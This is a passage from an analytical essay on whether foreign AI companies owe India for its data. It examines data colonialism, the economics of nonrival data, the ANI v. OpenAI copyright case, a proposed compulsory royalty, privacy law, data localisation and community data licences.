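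Kant's newer remarks don't contradict the literal wording of his February remark, which a small crop-advice model trained on Indian data would satisfy. A country can specialise in applications and still train some models of its own. But the newer remarks do conflict with how most reporters understood him in February, as calling for Indian rivals to ChatGPT. They also fit poorly with the urgency of his December speech, in which he compared India's stock of processors with OpenAI's plans and called for massive investment to close the gap.

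Kant's view of data changed more than his view of models. In February, he described India's data as something foreign companies took and would later charge for. In August, he cited that data as one reason to think India had not lost the AI race. The data could be both a loss and an advantage, but only if Indian companies or public bodies can profit from it.

That depends on which models the applications use, which Kant did not address in either report. An Indian farming app built on a closed American model would send farmers' questions abroad and pay for the answers, much like the arrangement he complained about in February, although AI providers usually don't train on business customers' data. If the app ran on Sarvam's model, or on a downloaded one in an Indian data centre, the developer could keep the questions and use them to improve the service. Kant's advice to concentrate on applications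 is therefore compatible with his February warning only if India also controls the models they use.

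## What is owed for data, and laws that could share the gains

An Indian developer that keeps its users' questions also keeps whatever those questions are worth. When they go to a foreign company, Kant's phrase "sold back to us" implies that the company owes something for them. His reported remarks leave most of the argument unstated, but it needs four premises:

- data from India and the rest of the Global South is valuable to AI companies;
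- the people who supply it receive no payment;
- foreign companies keep the gains;
- this is unfair.

### Data colonialism

The best-known academic version of this argument is the theory of data colonialism, which the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies appropriate human life by turning it into data, much as empires appropriated land and labour. Colonists described inhabited land as empty and therefore free to take, and technology companies similarly treat data as a by-product that would otherwise go to waste. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out to indigenous Americans in a language they did not understand.

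Couldry and Mejias compare data collection to colonialism because both secure a steady supply of a resource on terms that the taker sets. An obvious objection is that colonised people suffered conquest and forced labour, while a ChatGPT user can close the app. Couldry and Mejias accept that the violence is not comparable.

Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism supports Kant less than its name suggests, because they object to the collection of data itself, while Kant objects to foreigners profiting from it. Their criticism applies to data collected from a teenager in Ohio as much as from a farmer in Bihar. It would also apply to an Indian company that logged the farmer's questions to train its own model.

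*Data Rich* (Hao, 2026), an interview for a series on the New Delhi summit, extends the complaint to minerals and labour. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, argues that countries without capital offer their data, minerals and labour in exchange for influence and end up strengthening the rich countries. She quotes the two people who run Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, whose wording is almost identical to Kant's: "Now they're taking our data and trying to sell it back to us".

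Hao objects to calling poorer countries "data rich", a phrase close to Kant's description of India later in 2026. She wants these countries to stop copying Silicon Valley's large models and build small, specialised systems with the people who will use them. Her advice on what to build is useful, but in the interview she does not estimate what the data is worth or say who should pay for it.

Raghavan and others prefer the comparison with cotton, whose history is harsher than the slogan implies. India was a leading exporter of cotton cloth before British rule. Britain banned most printed cottons at home in 1721 and later charged heavy duties on Indian cloth, while British cloth entered India at low rates. From 1896 the colonial government also taxed cloth from Indian mills at 3.5 per cent, so that an import duty would not give them an advantage over Lancashire.

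India therefore lost less from selling raw cotton than from rules that held back its manufacturers. No comparable rule stops Sarvam from training a model on Indian text. The nearest modern equivalent is US export controls on advanced processors, which do not concern data.

### What the economics changes

Economists call data nonrival because, unlike cotton, it can be used by any number of companies at once. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model, from *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), society gains when many firms use the same data, but a firm that owns data tends to hoard it for fear of helping a competitor. If consumers own the data instead, they can sell it to several firms and weigh the money against their privacy, which brings society close to the best possible outcome. A ban on sharing does badly because each firm then has only the data it collected.

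Because data is nonrival, India keeps the data it gives, but nonrivalry also supports a better complaint than the one Kant made. OpenAI's logs of Indian conversations could improve Indian models too, without making OpenAI's own models worse, but OpenAI has good commercial reasons not to share them. India loses out because its own developers can't use those logs. Giving them access to a copy would address that loss more directly than a payment would.

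Another difficulty is how little each person's data adds. Suppose that

*value of a model = constant × (amount of data)^0.06*

where the 0.06 is an assumption. Doubling the data then raises the value by about 4 per cent. The model is worthless without any data, yet if each supplier received only what their own data added, all the payments together would come to 6 per cent of its value. If India supplied 15 per cent of the data and withdrew all of it, the value would fall by about 1 per cent.

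On these assumptions, even a national boycott would give India little bargaining power over a general-purpose model. It would give India much more over a model's ability to use Marathi, because people in India write nearly all Marathi text.

Users also get a service in return. For example, a free year of ChatGPT Go would have cost ₹4,788 at the list price. But OpenAI gives the same service to people who switch training off, so it isn't strictly compensation for data. It also doesn't compensate an Indian blogger who has never used ChatGPT.

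The premise that the data is valuable holds for the collection as a whole and for local languages and tasks. The claim that suppliers go unpaid is true of most people who write on the web, only half true of chatbot users, and false of most data workers, who are paid but complain about how much they earn. Foreign companies keep the profits and expertise, but so far Indians have received a good deal of cheap or free AI, and Americans have supplied much more of the revenue.

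The arrangement is arguably unfair because millions of people helped to make something valuable and had no say in the terms. The complaint that India has lost its data fails, because India still has most of it.

### What each proposal would reach

The table covers six ways of changing those terms, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who would pay whom | Status | Chats | Published works | Data work |
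|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright lawsuit | AI company pays the publisher | Injunction refused; appeals pending | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory royalty | AI developers pay registered creators | Proposal | No | Yes | No |
| Data protection rules | Nobody pays users; fines go to the government | Main duties due in May 2027 | Yes | Rarely | Only workers' own personal data |
| Kant's hosting rule | AI companies pay for computing in India | Proposal | Yes | No | No |
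| Economic Survey's framework | Large companies support Indian research and training | Proposal | Yes | Possibly | Not directly |
| Community data licence | Outside users pay or help the community | In use for some datasets | No | Yes, if the community holds the rights | Yes, for recordings and labels it owns |

None of the Indian proposals would raise a data worker's pay. A moderator's labels usually belong to her employer or its client, so a copyright royalty, if it covered labels at all, would go to the company that owns them.

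### The Delhi case against OpenAI

Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in 2024 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. He held that the training was prima facie lawful, meaning lawful on a first view of the evidence, but there has not yet been a full trial.

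Indian copyright law allows copying without permission only for listed purposes. One is "fair dealing" for "private or personal use, including research". OpenAI acknowledged that it had stored ANI's articles at least temporarily, and the judge held that temporary storage counts as copying. According to *From CCH to ChatGPT* (Geist, 2026), the training claim therefore depended on whether the copying was fair dealing.

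According to SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the judge first held that training is private research, because it happens inside the company and gives outsiders no access to the articles. He read the exception as covering companies and commercial research too, because Parliament wrote "non-commercial" into other exceptions but not this one. He then held that the dealing was fair because ChatGPT does not replace a news agency, ANI produced no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue, and the public benefits from the model.

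ANI also complained about ChatGPT's answers. The judge found that the answers did not reproduce a substantial part of ANI's articles, and that ANI had not shown that the models had memorised its text. He concluded that ChatGPT had probably retrieved the articles in ANI's examples from outside sources while answering. Geist notes that ANI had not pleaded retrieval as a form of infringement.

The judge wrote that stopping OpenAI would hurt millions of Indian users, "many of whom would not be paid subscribers". SpicyIP notes that much of this public benefit depends on free versions of ChatGPT. If AI companies dropped their free plans and charged the high prices Kant forecasts, the public-benefit argument for letting them train on Indian text without paying would weaken. The judge did not make free access a condition, but SpicyIP suggests that policymakers consider requiring free versions or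 open weights.

The ruling also shows why suppliers who each contribute a little data are in a weak position. OpenAI told the court that ANI's articles were a minuscule fraction of its training data. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge considered it "economically unviable" to build a model if training required licences from many sources. So a supplier has too little data to bargain alone, and developers can't afford to pay every supplier. This supports a single collective licence, which the judge's remark about multiple licences does not rule out.

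*Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out ANI's main arguments on appeal. ANI says that treating commercial copying on this scale as private research stretches the exception beyond what Parliament wrote. OpenAI says ANI's articles are a very small part of its data, and ANI replies that losing them can then hardly harm AI development. ANI also points out that OpenAI pays the Financial Times and other publishers for news content, which would make little sense if training on it were free. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because such deals can also cover showing current articles in answers, but the deals do prove that a market for news content exists.

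OpenAI is challenging a different part of the July ruling, in which the judge held that the Delhi court could hear the case because ANI has its main office there. On 21 November OpenAI asked the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). The appeal was due for hearing on 5 December.

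If OpenAI wins on that point but ANI persuades the judges that training is not fair dealing, Indian developers would be worse off than American ones. Sarvam trains in India, so it would need licences for Indian articles. OpenAI could train on the same articles in Texas without paying and then sell the model in India.

### A compulsory royalty

A government committee proposed a collective licence in December 2025. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published the proposal as a working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). The committee rejected both free use of copyrighted works and licences that each creator negotiates separately, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

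Under the proposed scheme, any developer could train on any copyrighted work it had lawfully accessed, and creators could not refuse. Developers that make money from their models would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue to a new non-profit body, which would pass the money to one organisation for each class of work, such as music or books. Those organisations would pay the creators who had registered with them. A government-run committee would set the rate and review it every three years. Developers would also owe royalties for past training.

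The scheme would cover newspapers, books, songs and perhaps blogs, but not chats. A long message to ChatGPT may qualify as a literary work, but its author has already accepted terms that let OpenAI use it and is unlikely to register it.

The committee has not decided on a royalty rate, so the figures below are invented. Assume that one AI company earns $30 billion a year worldwide, 2 per cent of it from India, and that the royalty rate is also 2 per cent. Assume too that the company has 200 million Indian users and that a million Indian creators register.

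| Revenue on which the company pays | Royalty per year | If shared among Indian users | If shared among registered creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, $30 billion | $600 million | $3 each (₹285) | $600 each |
| Indian only, $600 million | $12 million | 6 cents each (₹6) | $12 each |

The sums per user are hypothetical, because the scheme pays only creators. Even the larger sum is 6 per cent of the price of a year of ChatGPT Go. The royalty would have to be about 34 per cent of worldwide revenue to cover that price for every user. A royalty could support some writers and musicians, but it could not make AI affordable.

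Basing the royalty on worldwide revenue makes it large enough to be worth collecting, but other countries could do the same. If 50 countries each charged 2 per cent of worldwide revenue, the company would owe all of its revenue. A system that every country could adopt would have to base the royalty on domestic revenue or split a single worldwide payment among countries, and either would leave India with much less than $600 million.

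Some of the money might also leave India. Most of the text models train on is in English, and the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, generally requires India to treat foreign authors like its own. If American and British publishers could register, they might claim a large part of a fund meant to compensate Indians.

The location of the training is a bigger problem. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, argues that Indian copyright law covers only copying inside India, so a company could avoid the royalty by training elsewhere. It adds that the proposal sets no minimum revenue, so a small Indian developer that trains at home would pay from its first sale.

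The centre also doubts that the organisations could verify who wrote what among so many works. It sees another unfairness in that the licence would cover past training but require lawful access only from now on. A company that had trained on pirated books could therefore make that training legal by paying the royalty.

Parliament could avoid the problem of location by taxing companies that sell AI in India, wherever they train it. India has tried similar taxes before, charging foreign companies 6 per cent on online advertising and 2 per cent on online sales. It had dropped both by April 2025, after the United States objected and threatened tariffs.

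The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second working paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The July ruling makes the proposal harder to justify as a remedy for infringement, because training that counts as fair dealing does not infringe. Parliament could still create a right to payment, since the judge was interpreting existing law.

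### The data protection rules

Privacy law covers the conversations that copyright does not. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 and issued the rules in November 2025. As notified, the rules take effect in stages. The data protection board came first, companies that manage people's consent could register a year later, and the main duties of businesses begin in May 2027.

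The Act applies to foreign companies that offer services in India, even if they process the data abroad. It requires consent that is specific, informed and given by a clear action. Before consenting, people must receive a notice that they can read in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. This partly answers the Requerimiento comparison, at least on language.

A setting that allows training unless the user finds it and turns it off may not meet that standard. Companies could reply that users supply their chats voluntarily, which the Act accepts as a basis for some processing, so the board or the courts will have to decide. If they require users to opt in explicitly, the supply of Indian chats could fall sharply, because people who rarely change defaults would leave training off. Companies might then offer something in return for consent, such as higher usage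 limits, and Indian users would be compensated for their conversations for the first time.

The law has large gaps for this purpose:

- It does not cover personal details that people have made public themselves, so it does little about web text.
- Once a company has removed everything that identifies a person, what remains of a chat is no longer personal data.
- A user who withdraws consent can stop further use, but this does not remove what a model has already learned.
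- The Act gives nobody a right to payment. The penalty for most breaches is at most ₹50 crore, about $5 million, and the money goes to the government.

In *Towards AI sovereignty*, written before the rules, Vipra (2025) sees more potential in the Act's basic idea. The Act calls a company that holds personal data a "data fiduciary", meaning someone who must act in another person's interest. Vipra thinks this could let people challenge the use of their data to train models that eliminate their jobs, though she cites other scholars who find that the Act's provisions do not create such a duty.

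Consent managers, the companies that could register from November 2026, come closest to the arrangement that works best in Jones and Tonetti's model. They are meant to give people one place to grant, review and withdraw consent. In principle, the student in Nagpur could use one to send her ChatGPT conversations to an Indian developer as well. But the Act entitles her only to a summary of her data, not to the portable copy an earlier draft would have guaranteed, so OpenAI can decline to take part.

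### Keeping data and models in India

Besides asking for foreign models to run in India, Kant said in his December 2025 speech that applications using large language models should not send any user data out of the country, IANS reported. He expected this to bring investment in computing and strengthen privacy. Foreign companies would spend more in India, but the money would go to data centres, power suppliers and builders rather than to the people who provided the data.

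The rule would also fail to keep the value of the data in India. OpenAI could store the Nagpur student's chat in Mumbai, train a model on it there and send the adjusted parameters to California, along with everything the model had learned from the chat. To stop this, India would have to ban the export of parameters trained on Indian data, and companies might then offer Indians an older model or none.

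Vipra notes that storing data in India can make data protection rules easier to enforce and give the country something to bargain with in trade talks. India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data in the country since 2018. The November 2025 rules would let the government impose part of what Kant wants without a new law. It would first have to designate the most significant companies, and could then name kinds of personal data that they must keep in India.

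In January 2026, the finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025-26 proposed a looser approach to data location, under which data could leave India but companies using it on a large scale would keep an up-to-date copy in the country. Regulators could trace where the data went and, if necessary, order a company to delete it, retrain a model or stop using it. The duties would apply above certain thresholds, such as a large number of Indian users, and would be lighter for startups and developers of sovereign models.

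Companies that earn substantial money from Indian data would also contribute to AI in India. They could choose to train models for local problems, fund research in proportion to their revenue from that data, give data or computing power to public trusts, or support laboratories or courses. Companies that comply would get access to government datasets and contracts.

This proposal fits the economics best, because it treats data as something that several parties can use and calls for a share of the gains. It is still only a chapter in an annual review, and companies could satisfy it cheaply, for example by counting a laboratory they already planned to build in Bengaluru as their contribution. The payments linked to revenue depend on knowing how much income comes from Indian data, which nobody can currently measure. Losing access to government contracts would also be a weak threat to a company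 that earns its money from consumers.

Keeping a second copy of Indians' conversations for regulators to inspect would create its own privacy problem. It would be a target for hackers, and the state might be tempted to use it for other purposes. The 2023 Act lets the government exempt its own agencies. The economists also want copies of "derived artefacts". If that includes trained models, companies would probably resist it more than any payment.

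They may also overestimate India's bargaining position. They expect companies to need new human-written text because models "collapse" when they train on synthetic data. That can happen when models train repeatedly on their own output, but NVIDIA improved its Indian-language scores with a mixture of translated and human-written text.

### Licences that communities write

Communities can set terms for data they hold without legislation. Te Hiku Media had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted learners to be able to search them. It built its own speech recognition tool to transcribe them and consulted the community throughout. Hao reports that one principle from the beginning was that the data would not go to large technology companies. Te Hiku's licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, and allows uses that benefit Māori people.

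African researchers have written licences that charge some users and not others. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, users in developing countries get easier terms, while those in rich countries are expected to share the benefits with the community. The Esethu licence, first used for a collection of isiXhosa speech from South Africa, lets Africans use the data freely and charges outside companies, and the money goes towards more data.

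These licences work best where a single organisation holds a scarce collection. A company that wants good te reo recordings has few other sources, so Te Hiku can refuse or set conditions. The licences can also cover data work, since a community that pays people to record and label speech can charge for the result and pay them again. ChatGPT conversations are out of scope because OpenAI holds them.

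A licence also cannot protect what is already online. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on web audio that included Māori. In India, the July ruling makes this weakness worse. Fair dealing needs no permission, so if the ruling stands, a developer might train on a published Marathi dataset and ignore its licence conditions. The judge also held that fair dealing does not require lawful access to the copy. A community could still keep its recordings offline and make each user sign a contract.

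The compulsory royalty would also conflict with these licences, because it removes a creator's right to refuse. A community that posted its stories online could claim a small payment but could not keep them out of a foreign model, as Te Hiku set out to do.

NVIDIA used the Indian dataset Sangraha for free. Under terms like Esethu's, it would have had to pay, and the money could have funded more text in languages such as Dogri. But NVIDIA might instead have gone without the dataset, and its partnership with AI4Bharat produced a translated corpus that Indian developers can now use for free. Charging makes more sense for data that companies cannot easily replace, such as recordings of Bhojpuri speakers, than for ordinary Hindi web pages.
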